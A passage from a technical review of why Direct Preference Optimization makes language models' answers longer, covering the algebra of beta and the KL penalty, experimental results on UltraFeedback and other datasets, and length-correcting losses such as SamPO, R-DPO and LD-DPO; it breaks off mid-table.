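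On a shared test set, the reported reward curve for training on the long-chosen subset resembled the one for the full data, while training on short-chosen pairs gave far lower rewards. But chosen responses in UltraFeedback are longer on average, so a policy that has learned to favour short answers would give lower rewards to the chosen responses in such a test set. We can't tell from the curves whether the loss measured quality poorly or the policy learned the preference in its training data.

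Selecting pairs by length could also make the two subsets differ in topic and quality. When a judge that usually prefers long answers picks the short one, the long answer may contain an error or ramble, or the prompt may call for a brief reply. In experiments with modified versions of UltraFeedback, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response affected results far more than the size of the quality gap. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), training on pairs selected by length alone gave much worse results than training on pairs selected by implicit reward. That comparison doesn't show whether selecting by length is worse than selecting at random. Lu and colleagues also had no random subset of 27,000 pairs as a control.

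Differences in quality can't fully explain the collapse, because training with the balanced reward on the same short-chosen pairs avoided it. They could still explain why the two subsets gave different results under standard DPO.

### Reversing or shrinking the gap

Swapping the labels within the same pairs avoids the selection problem. Geng and colleagues did this for the number of bold section headings rather than length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before this training. They trained it with DPO on responses with two or three headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

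| Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

A consistent difference of one heading between chosen and rejected responses made the DPO-trained model turn nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone reduced the heading count to 4.4. So DPO followed the direction of the difference within each pair and went far beyond anything in the data. The experiment tested headings, not length, and didn't vary the loss, but it shows that a surface feature can increase greatly when it predicts every label.

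Geng and colleagues' larger experiments show that rejected responses can be longer on average without causing a collapse. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the original Tülu 3 data. IFEval rose from 71.3 to 78.6. Unlike in Lu and colleagues' short-chosen subset, the chosen responses in these pairs are shorter only on average, so brevity doesn't predict every label. The loss may also differ, because Geng and colleagues took their settings from the Tülu 3 recipe, and Curci and colleagues credit the Tülu 3 developers with showing that a length-normalized loss works better than the original.

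The Olmo 3 developers shrank the length gap between chosen and rejected responses instead of reversing it. For their chat model, they filtered the single-turn and multi-turn chat pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. They tried several cutoffs and chose the final model by comparing performance with answer length and by reading outputs. The filter made the model's answers substantially shorter. It also lowered scores on maths benchmarks, where longer working helps, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests.

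After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model trained on filtered pairs outperformed the one trained on unfiltered pairs. The developers suggest that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage. Because filtering removes whole pairs, it may also change the quality and topics of those that remain, as in the UltraFeedback split. But the developers observed answer length directly, and it changed in the expected direction.

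The filter's effect may not depend on the summed reward. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) divides each log-ratio by response length in its "OLMo setting", which it applies to the earlier OLMo 2. If Olmo 3 used the same loss, a length gap in the data can lengthen answers even without a summed reward, perhaps because the chosen response still ends later than the rejected one.

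Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, keeps the pairs and the summed reward unchanged but adds a term for the judges' length bonus to the margin in the loss. It learns this bonus together with the policy. When the longer response wins, the bonus can account for part of the win, so the pair changes the policy less. The bonus starts at zero and the policy starts at the reference model. In their experiments, the bonus then absorbed much of the judges' shared preference for length, although the labels alone don't guarantee this.

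In the MultiPref dataset, 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of responses, and four people judged each pair. A response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Training on MultiPref with standard DPO raised the average answer length of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 289 to 385 tokens, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 310 to 378. Two versions of BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

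Ferrara and colleagues checked for remaining bias by measuring how often the implicit reward agreed with the judges on new pairs. Under standard DPO, the smaller model's agreement was 12.6 percentage points higher on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs. The two versions of BA-DPO cut this difference to 1.9 and 0.1 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The model's answers were still about 50 tokens longer than before training. This remaining growth could come from a real preference for fuller content, from length differences too small to count as long, or from the summed reward, and the experiment can't separate these.

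The same judges favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, with log-odds advantages of 0.98 for formatted responses and 0.99 for long ones. Standard DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. A token count and a percentage aren't directly comparable, and Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown share for answer length. Still, training had very different effects on the two features, despite the judges' nearly equal preference for them.

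## How a slight preference for length becomes much longer answers

In the two datasets behind the early evidence of verbosity, the chosen responses were only three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues point out that models trained with classical RLHF also become far more verbose than the length differences in the data would suggest. The objective that DPO solves can produce this mismatch because its best policy is the one with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, rather than the one that best imitates the chosen responses. At common values of beta, the penalty does little to stop answers from getting longer.

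### A reward of 0.0005 per token

Suppose the learned reward gives every response $c$ points per token, on top of a part $r_0$ that doesn't depend on length. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, so for a response of $T$ tokens

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,T}{\beta}\right)$$

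Suppose each extra token adds $c = 0.0005$ to the reward. An answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good rival then scores 0.05 more, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 51.2% chance of winning, or odds of 1.05 to 1. Few people would notice such a preference, but the optimal policy raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the longer one becomes 1.65 times as likely as the shorter one at $\beta = 0.1$, and 2.7 times as likely at $\beta = 0.05$.

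The effect on average length depends on how the reference model's lengths are distributed. Suppose the model stops with probability 0.01 at every token, so its answers average 100 tokens. The reweighting multiplies the probability of continuing by $e^{c/\beta}$, which gives a new constant stopping probability of $1 - 0.99\,e^{c/\beta}$. For comparison, the last column of the table assumes a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 74 tokens. Reweighting a bell curve shifts it by $c/\beta$ times its variance without changing its shape.

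| Beta | Odds for an answer 100 tokens longer | Mean length, constant chance of stopping | Mean length, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 111 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 199 | 127 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | about 19,900 | 155 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the constant-stopping policy hardly ever stops. Once $\beta$ falls to about 0.0497, the reweighted probabilities no longer add up to a finite total, and no optimal policy exists.

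The two columns differ because the mean length rises with $c/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the current length distribution. The bell curve's variance stays at 5,476, while the constant-stopping distribution's variance starts at 9,900 and grows as the distribution stretches, reaching about 39,000 when the mean is 199. The increase depends mostly on how many long answers the reference model already writes, because the exponential factor is largest for those.

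Each case resembles a real dataset. If the chosen responses in the Anthropic dialogues had a constant chance of stopping and the same mean length, their median would be 55 tokens and their standard deviation 79, close to the actual 57 and 74. A bell curve fits these responses poorly because it would give a seventh of them a negative length. The Reddit summaries look much more like a bell curve, since their mean and median are nearly equal and their spread is small.

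Making answers much longer also adds little KL divergence. Lowering the chance of stopping at each token from 1% to 0.5% doubles the mean length, but the divergence over a whole response is only 0.30. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is therefore 0.03, less than the 0.05 of reward from the extra tokens. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's KL divergence and the length of its answers across their values of $\beta$, including in runs with a length penalty.

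### From the gap in the data to the length of the answers

The value of $c$ above is made up, but a dataset's length gap implies one. The following estimate is algebra and not a published result. Suppose both responses in a pair come from the reference model, whose answers to a given prompt have a length variance of $V$. If the lengths differ by $D$ tokens, the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(cD)$, or about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{cD}{4}$ when $cD$ is small. The chosen response is then longer by $cD^2/2$ on average. Since $D^2$ averages $2V$, the mean gap between chosen and rejected lengths is $cV$. For a bell curve, the optimal policy's mean length rises by $cV/\beta$. The variance cancels:

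$$\text{growth in mean length} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{mean chosen length} - \text{mean rejected length}}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a length gap of three tokens in the data becomes a gap of thirty tokens in the answers. This estimate depends on reward and length only through their covariance, so it also holds if judges don't care about length itself but reward something correlated with it.

| Dataset | Mean length | Gap | Growth at $\beta = 0.5$ | Growth at $\beta = 0.1$ | Growth at $\beta = 0.05$ |
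|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 78 | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Reddit summaries | 37 | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

For the summaries at $\beta = 0.1$, the bell curve predicts answers about 1.7 times as long as those in the data. It understates the growth for the dialogues, whose lengths have a long tail. If we instead assume a constant chance of stopping at each token, their mean length at $\beta = 0.1$ rises from 78 to about 157 tokens, and at $\beta = 0.05$ there is no finite optimum.

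Park and colleagues' models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, so the estimate is in the right range, though the match is probably closer than its assumptions justify. The estimate still makes the doubling much easier to explain, because a tiny gap in the data is enough to produce it when beta is small, even if the loss values long responses correctly. Classical RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same beta would have the same optimum.

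### What the calculation leaves out

Training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. The 34-token gap in one version of UltraFeedback implies that responses would grow by 340 tokens at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$. In the 2024 experiments below, they grew by at most 110 tokens. Part of this shortfall may arise because other models wrote the responses in the data, but most runs make only one to three passes through the data at a low learning rate, which alone would leave a policy well short of the optimum.

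Long training on few pairs could also produce a larger effective $c$ than the judges' preferences justify. The formula assumes that the policy learns the 51% and stops there, but a pair usually appears with a single label, so a large enough model can keep lowering the loss on it by widening the margin. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) contrasts DPO with IPO, a related loss that has a finite target margin.

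A constant reward per token is also an extrapolation, because the data constrain $c$ only over the lengths they contain. Judges who prefer 150 tokens to 100 may dislike 1,500. In the constant-stopping example, answers of more than 500 tokens make up 0.7% of the reference model's output and 8% of the optimal policy's at $\beta = 0.1$. Much of the growth therefore happens at lengths where the data barely constrain the reward.

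Finally, every experiment caps the length of its outputs, which can hide runaway growth in length. The policy with a mean of 19,900 tokens would average 254 under a limit of 256 tokens and 998 under a limit of 1,024.

The formula applies to the reward summed over tokens. A loss that averages over tokens, as in *Limite 1B*, has a different optimum, and its beta isn't comparable to these betas.

### Twice as long within a tenth of an epoch

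Park and colleagues (2024) ran what is still the most direct test of how length depends on beta. For each dataset, they trained models with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model to prompts it hadn't seen in training. Average length rose as beta fell, as the reweighting predicts. Many answers fell outside the data's range of lengths, so the models were not simply copying the longer responses.

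They also tracked one run on the dialogues, at $\beta = 0.1$, through two epochs (full passes through the data). Within the first 10% of the first epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as those of the SFT model. The win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, but length and KL divergence kept rising afterward.

The original DPO paper reported that performance on these dialogues peaks within a few hundred gradient steps. Park and colleagues think length explains this early convergence. They suggest that the policy quickly learns to write longer answers, which the judge favors, and never learns the harder features of the data. A run with a length penalty supports this explanation, since its win rate kept improving through both epochs.

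The judge's bias toward length makes the later part of the curve more informative than the peak. If GPT-4 favors long answers, the win rate should have kept rising as the answers grew longer. It didn't, so either extra length had stopped improving GPT-4's ratings or the answers were getting worse in some other way. The figures don't show which, and they cover only one model size and one dataset.

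DPO probably learns length first because preferences about content differ from prompt to prompt, while a consistent length gap keeps shifting the probability of stopping in the same direction. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite a more general result by Moya and colleagues that, from the first gradient step, DPO learns any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses.

### The same data, different growth

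Most later experiments from 2024 used UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$ and counted the tokens in responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Lu and colleagues report such runs in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, and Liu and colleagues ran six more. In the table, "base" means that Liu and colleagues themselves fine-tuned the pretrained model on conversations before DPO. The chat and instruct models are the developers' own releases.

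| Starting model | Experiment | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | +110 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | +1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 326 | 393 | +67 |
| Llama3-8B base | Liu and colleagues | 167 | 235 | +68 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Liu and colleagues | 452 | 487 | +35 |
| Llama2-13B base | Liu and colleagues | 220 | 266 | +46 |
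| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 373 | 437 | +64 |
| Qwen2-7B base | Liu and colleagues | 173 | 204 | +31 |

DPO usually makes a model's answers longer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers grew by a fifth in Liu and colleagues' experiment and not at all in Lu and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of growth to the starting model, which Meta had already trained with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues started from the same release.

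Epochs are a poor measure of how much a model has trained, because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the batch size. Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs, and their settings imply batches of 128 pairs, which gives about 1,430 updates. Liu and colleagues trained for only one epoch, but with batches of 32, which gives about 1,875. They also used a higher peak learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ against $4 \times 10^{-7}$). Yamamoto and Kawahara treat the learning rate times the number of steps as a rough measure of how far training moves the parameters. That product is about 1.6 times as large for Liu and colleagues' Llama run as for Lu and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which makes the product 2.5 times as large as for their Llama run, and its answers lengthened the most of all.

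This ordering is suggestive but not conclusive. Liu and colleagues gave all six of their models the same settings, and growth still ranged from 31 to 68 tokens. The untrained Llama model also averaged 421 tokens in one experiment and 326 in the other on the same prompts, a difference larger than the growth to be explained. Sampling settings, prompt templates or output limits must have differed, and any of these could also affect the measured growth.

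Starting length seems to affect growth less than one might think. In Liu and colleagues' runs, answers from both versions of Llama3-8B grew by almost the same number of tokens, although one version's answers started out twice as long. The simple model of stopping predicts this. A policy that writes long answers has a small chance $h$ of stopping at each token, and a pair pushes on its stopping logit in proportion to $h$. A given push lengthens its answers in proportion to $1/h$. The two effects cancel, so growth in tokens depends on the length gap in the data and not on the starting length. The Qwen2 models don't fit this prediction, since the instruct version's answers grew twice as much as the base version's.

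Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the one clear case of shortening. After training, its average answer fell from 359 to 321 tokens on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, but grew by 64 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. The other five models' answers grew on both benchmarks. The MT-Bench drop totals about 3,000 tokens, so a few very long answers before training could account for it. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write more on open-ended requests and less on the maths or coding questions that make up part of MT-Bench.

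Model size made little difference to how much DPO lengthened answers in the Tulu 2 family. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the released models' average answer lengths before and after DPO, apparently in words. The average rose from 204 to 283 (39%) for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 193 to 277 (44%) for the 13-billion one, and from 184 to 267 (45%) for the 70-billion one. This differs from the scaling study of Pythia models, which had suggested that small models rely more on length.

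The longer answers were also somewhat better, or at least a judge liked them better at equal length. When Hu and colleagues compared each model with GPT-4 reference answers in the same range of lengths, DPO still raised the win rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. Against AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answers, the gains were 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, so most of the improvement remained after matching for length. Liu and colleagues used length-controlled win rates, which adjust statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers, and found that these also rose for all six models, though by only 0.1 to 4.2 points.

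### Repeating DPO with a new reference model

Iterative DPO replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy and trains again. The reweighting formula gives a simple prediction. If each round reaches its optimum for the same reward, every round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ once more, and after $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

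When each of $k$ rounds uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the result is the optimal policy for a single round at $\beta/k$. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one at 0.05, which in the constant-stopping example raises the mean length from 199 tokens to about 19,900. The KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, because each round measures divergence from the previous round's policy.

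In practice, answers grow much less. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Tulu2's answer length was 372 tokens with standard DPO and 400 with iterative DPO. Over three epochs, length rose throughout standard DPO and rose faster with iterative DPO. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 increased from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%, so the raw gain probably came from longer answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct was again an exception. Its answers shortened to 403 tokens with iterative DPO, and both win rates rose.

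They also trained Pythia 2.8B on the two older datasets. On the Reddit summaries at $\beta = 0.5$, outputs averaged 54 tokens with standard DPO and 67 with iterative DPO. On the dialogues at $\beta = 0.05$, the averages were 250 and 254, under an output limit of 256. With an average of 250, fewer than one answer in twenty can have been shorter than 128 tokens, and nearly all must have reached the limit or come close to it.

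This looks like the runaway that the formula predicts for the dialogues at that beta. But Lu and colleagues generated these models' responses by always picking the most likely next token, which often makes small models repeat themselves. They also don't report the SFT model's length. A DPO variant that barely beat the SFT model also averaged 246 tokens, so the SFT model may have been reaching the limit before any preference training.

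A small $\beta$ can also magnify shortening. With Lu and colleagues' length-balanced reward, Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote 424 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$ and 317 at $\beta = 0.01$.

### Newer models and the policy's own data

Newer models still write longer answers after standard DPO when the labels favour length. Ferrara and colleagues found this in 2026, and *Olmo 3* needed its length filter in late 2025. The final DPO stage for *Olmo 3* roughly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate, from 21.8% to 43.3%, so a large gain doesn't require longer answers.

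Geng and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same responses but chose the winners differently. In one run GPT-4o picked the winner, and in the other the larger model's response always won. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other model's. Since the responses were the same in both runs, the difference in length must come from the choice of winners. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's bias towards long responses is the cause.

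When the policy writes some of the training data, the rejected responses can be longer than the chosen ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained models on text containing new facts, then used DPO to help them recall those facts. The chosen response was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own reply. For questions about a set of long stories, the rejected response was longer in at least 98% of the pairs, typically two to three times as long. DPO shortened the answers from 28 words to 15.

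The shorter answers were no better. About two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct, and Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that by making them less likely, DPO also taught the model to stop giving reasons. When they used a modified loss that included reversing the labels on the correct ones, average length rose to 200 words halfway through the data and 382 at the end.

The typical answer grew much less in that second run than the average suggests. By the end, 14% of the answers ran to the length limit. Many of these gave an answer near the start, then repeated a sentence until the limit cut them off. If each of the 14% was over 1,000 words, together they account for at least 140 words of the 382-word average.

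The same may be true of an odd result in their second task, which asked about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's current team. Standard DPO cut the mean answer length from 7 words to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 3 for Gemma4-E2B, but raised it from 6 to 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model's mean would be 40 if 3% of its answers ran to 1,200 words and the rest shrank to 4, but it could also be 40 if its answers grew longer in general.

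Preference data built from a policy's own answers therefore has no fixed effect on length. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to rank one model's own answers, and the rejected answers were slightly longer. Chen and colleagues instead ranked a policy's answers by its implicit reward, and the chosen answers were far longer. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap that large would strongly push the next round towards longer answers.

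## What changing the sum reveals about the cause

If the sum over tokens makes DPO-trained models wordy, changing the sum should shorten their answers. Researchers have tried several such changes since 2024, and nearly all give shorter answers than standard DPO. These results don't establish that the sum is the cause, because two corrections that keep the sum also shorten answers, and dividing by length changes beta as well.

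### What each correction removes

SamPO is the length-balanced reward that Lu and colleagues used in their experiment with long and short chosen responses. It sums the log-ratios of all tokens in the shorter response and of an equal number drawn at random from the longer one. Averaged over many draws, the margin is $\beta \min(T_w, T_l)(m_w - m_l)$. Its averaged variant, DPO-SANorm, replaces the minimum with the mean of the two lengths, which leaves exactly the per-token part of DPO's margin.

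Length-normalized DPO divides each response's summed log-ratio by its own token count, so the margin is just $\beta(m_w - m_l)$.

LD-DPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, leaves token log-probabilities unchanged up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies each later one by a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\kappa = 0$ ignores all tokens in the longer response beyond the length of the shorter one.

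R-DPO does not change the sum. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation, which adds $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ to the margin. When the chosen response is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 2 and a weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ of 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88.

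The table compares the margins for a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected response. Every token log-ratio is 0.02 and $\beta = 0.1$. For LD-DPO, the example down-weights the reference model's log-probabilities in the same way as the policy's.

| Loss | Margin | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta(T_w m_w - T_l m_l)$ | +0.4 |
| SamPO, averaged over draws | $\beta \min(T_w, T_l)(m_w - m_l)$ | 0 |
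| DPO-SANorm | $\beta\,\frac{T_w + T_l}{2}(m_w - m_l)$ | 0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $\beta(m_w - m_l)$ | 0 |
| LD-DPO, $\kappa = 0.5$ | DPO's, with later tokens at half weight | +0.2 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | DPO's, plus $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ | +2.4 |

SimPO averages over tokens, drops the reference model, and sets a minimum target margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. A difference between SimPO and DPO could come from any of these three changes.

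Lu and colleagues list a method called "Length-normed DPO" in their results tables. The name suggests an average over tokens, but they cite Park and colleagues for the method, so it is R-DPO's penalty.

### Shorter answers without touching the sum

Liu and colleagues compared most of these losses on the same six models, all trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled win rate in brackets.

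| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B base | 220 (6.6) | 266 (6.7) | 246 (7.3) | 259 (8.8) | 198 (7.6) | 208 (10.4) |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 (23.5) | 487 (25.5) | 471 (26.4) | 484 (26.1) | 461 (26.3) | 449 (28.2) |
| Llama3-8B base | 167 (8.4) | 235 (12.6) | 194 (10.0) | 200 (14.6) | 155 (12.2) | 144 (16.8) |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 (38.3) | 393 (40.2) | 374 (39.1) | 368 (40.8) | 318 (41.1) | 308 (44.0) |
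| Qwen2-7B base | 173 (7.6) | 204 (10.2) | 181 (12.1) | 187 (10.9) | 168 (8.8) | 155 (12.1) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 (34.1) | 437 (35.6) | 430 (35.1) | 399 (37.1) | 365 (38.9) | 356 (40.9) |

LD-DPO does best overall. Liu and colleagues report that its answers were 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than DPO's, although the largest reduction in their table, from 235 tokens to 144, is 38.7%. In all six cases, its answers were shorter than those of the model before preference training, and its win rate was higher than DPO's. Part of this lead may come from tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\kappa$, and the best one ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for the three chat and instruct models and was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower for their base versions. They used the same R-DPO penalty for every model.

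R-DPO is the more informative case because it shortened DPO's answers by 5% to 34%, nearly as much as LD-DPO did, without changing the summed reward. If a penalty outside the sum can undo the growth in length, then shortening answers by changing the sum does not show that the sum caused the growth.

The quality of R-DPO's answers is less certain. Park and colleagues report that penalised models trained at a low beta wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models at $\beta = 0.5$, with win rates about 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. *Reward Bias Substitution* objects to this comparison because the betas differ. When both models were trained at a beta of 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 0.56 to about 0.45. Park and colleagues call this decline statistically insignificant, but the later paper disagrees. With 256 answers per model,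 a drop of 0.11 is about two and a half standard errors, so the later paper is probably right, though each setting had only one training run.

By the estimate in the previous section, the length gap in the dialogues corresponds to a reward of about 0.0007 per token. Park and colleagues set the penalty at 0.01, about 14 times as much. That should have made the answers shorter than the SFT model's, but they came out slightly longer. The estimate could be too low, because two replies to one prompt may differ less in length than replies across the dataset. But for the penalty merely to cancel the preference, the standard deviation of length within a prompt would have to be about 20 tokens, compared with 74 overall. Something besides the judges' apparent preference for longer replies may therefore have added tokens.

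### How much of the growth goes with the length part

SamPO gives the closest thing to an estimate of how much length growth the sum causes. Its average margin has no length component, so the growth that remains under SamPO must have another source. In the six experiments above, SamPO removed 9% to 59% of the growth that DPO caused. It removed the least from the two Llama2 models and the most from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose answers grew by 26 tokens instead of 64.

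Lu and colleagues ran their own comparison. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, the same dataset and benchmark that Liu and colleagues used. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues and Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the SFT model's. "DPO + SFT" is ordinary DPO with an added loss that keeps the chosen responses probable.

| Loss | Tulu2 tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Dialogue tokens | Win rate | Summary tokens | Win rate |
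|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 250 | 74.5 | 54 | 61.0 |
| DPO + SFT | 308 | 13.5 | 41 | 86.1 | 41 | 45.7 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 246 | 69.0 | 47 | 58.1 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 15 | 78.9 | 32 | 33.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 113 | 82.8 | 70 | 65.7 |
| DPO-SANorm | 283 | 14.5 | – | – | – | – |

Tulu2's responses averaged 262 tokens before preference training. DPO added 110 tokens, SamPO 77 and DPO-SANorm 21, so removing the length part eliminated 30% of the growth with SamPO and 81% with DPO-SANorm. On average, the two methods' margins differ only in one factor, which is the shorter response's length in SamPO and the mean length of the pair in DPO-SANorm. For a pair with 300 and 100 tokens, that factor is 100 in SamPO and 200 in DPO-SANorm.

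Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because they argue that averaging erases the variation between tokens. SamPO, their sampling method, had a higher length-controlled win rate than averaging, at 17.6% against 14.5%. But each method was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the random draws, the smaller factor or chance. They also tested SamPO on a much larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B. Thirty human annotators found 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable on average, compared with 72% for DPO and 70% before preference training. The largest gain was on logic and maths questions, from 73% to 84%. They do not report how long the answers were in this comparison.

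On the Reddit summaries, SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, averaging 70 tokens against 54, and the win rate also rose. If the length part of the margin were the main reason for DPO's verbosity, removing it should not have lengthened answers on one of the two datasets where researchers first noticed the problem.

The DPO + SFT result supports the same conclusion, since the method keeps the sum and still cut the average dialogue answer from 250 tokens to 41. It had the best dialogue win rate in the table. Its summaries were also short, but they lost to the SFT model's more often than they won. R-DPO's dialogue length may be an error, because the original table gives the same value, 246.28, for another method.

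SimPO's dialogue answers collapsed to an average of 14.77 tokens. Where the preferred reply in the dataset was "I'll give you the links.", the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being forced to choose between two answers. The SFT model's answers may also have run on to the output limit, which could make a curt reply look better. On the summaries, where omissions are easier to spot, SimPO won only a third of the comparisons. The same loss produced longer answers than DPO in three of the four setups that Meng and colleagues tested, so averaging over tokens does not by itself make a model's answers short.

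Meng and colleagues also removed only the length normalization from SimPO. With normalization, Mistral-7B base wrote answers 20% shorter on AlpacaEval 2 than without it, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote answers 6% longer. Normalization raised the length-controlled win rate from 11.9% to 21.5% for the base model and from 19.1% to 32.1% for the Instruct model. The test provides little evidence about DPO's sum, however, because SimPO without normalization has no reference model to offset the low log-probability of long texts.

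### Down-weighting only one side

In a more diagnostic experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues applied LD-DPO's down-weighting to the chosen responses only, to the rejected responses only, and to both.

| Down-weighted responses | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 393 | 40.2 |
| Chosen only | 352 | 43.4 |
| Rejected only | 351 | 42.2 |
| Both (LD-DPO) | 308 | 44.0 |

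Treating only the chosen or only the rejected responses shortened answers by 41 or 42 tokens, and treating both shortened them by 85. The two effects are about equal and roughly add up. This counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation, which largely leaves out the rejected responses.

The simple model of stopping predicts the results no better if it includes only the direct updates to the end token. Chosen and rejected responses enter the update with opposite signs, so reducing the weight of later tokens in one should move the stopping probability in the opposite direction from doing so in the other, but both ablations shortened the answers.

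The pair weights could explain why down-weighting later tokens shortens answers, if those tokens have negative log-ratios on average in long responses. Down-weighting them in a long chosen response raises its reward and widens the margin, so the pair has less influence on training. Down-weighting them in a long rejected response raises the rejected reward and narrows the margin, so a pair with a short winner has more influence. Both changes favour shorter answers, whereas with positive log-ratios both would favour longer ones. The ablation therefore fits the account that long dataset responses lose too much reward as the policy drifts, and that DPO overcorrects by making the policy less likely to stop. It does not fit the claim that long chosen responses receive too much reward. This is an inference from one model and one run per condition, and nobody has checked the signs of the log-ratios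 in these runs.

Answers got clearly shorter as $\kappa$ was lowered from 1 to 0.5, but their length changed much less below that. Quality on this model peaked at 0.5. At $\kappa = 0$, training ignores everything in the longer answer past the length of the shorter one, including content that may have made it the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra text reflects real preferences as well as a preference for length.

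### Where averaging helped and where it hurt

After SimPO's release, other researchers asked whether its length normalization would improve ordinary DPO. Meng and colleagues tested this with two Mistral-7B models in an appendix dated July 2024. They trained the base model on UltraFeedback, which they describe as having a strong length bias. They trained the instruct model on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model, in which the preferred and rejected answers were about equally long.

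| Setting | Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, length-biased data | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
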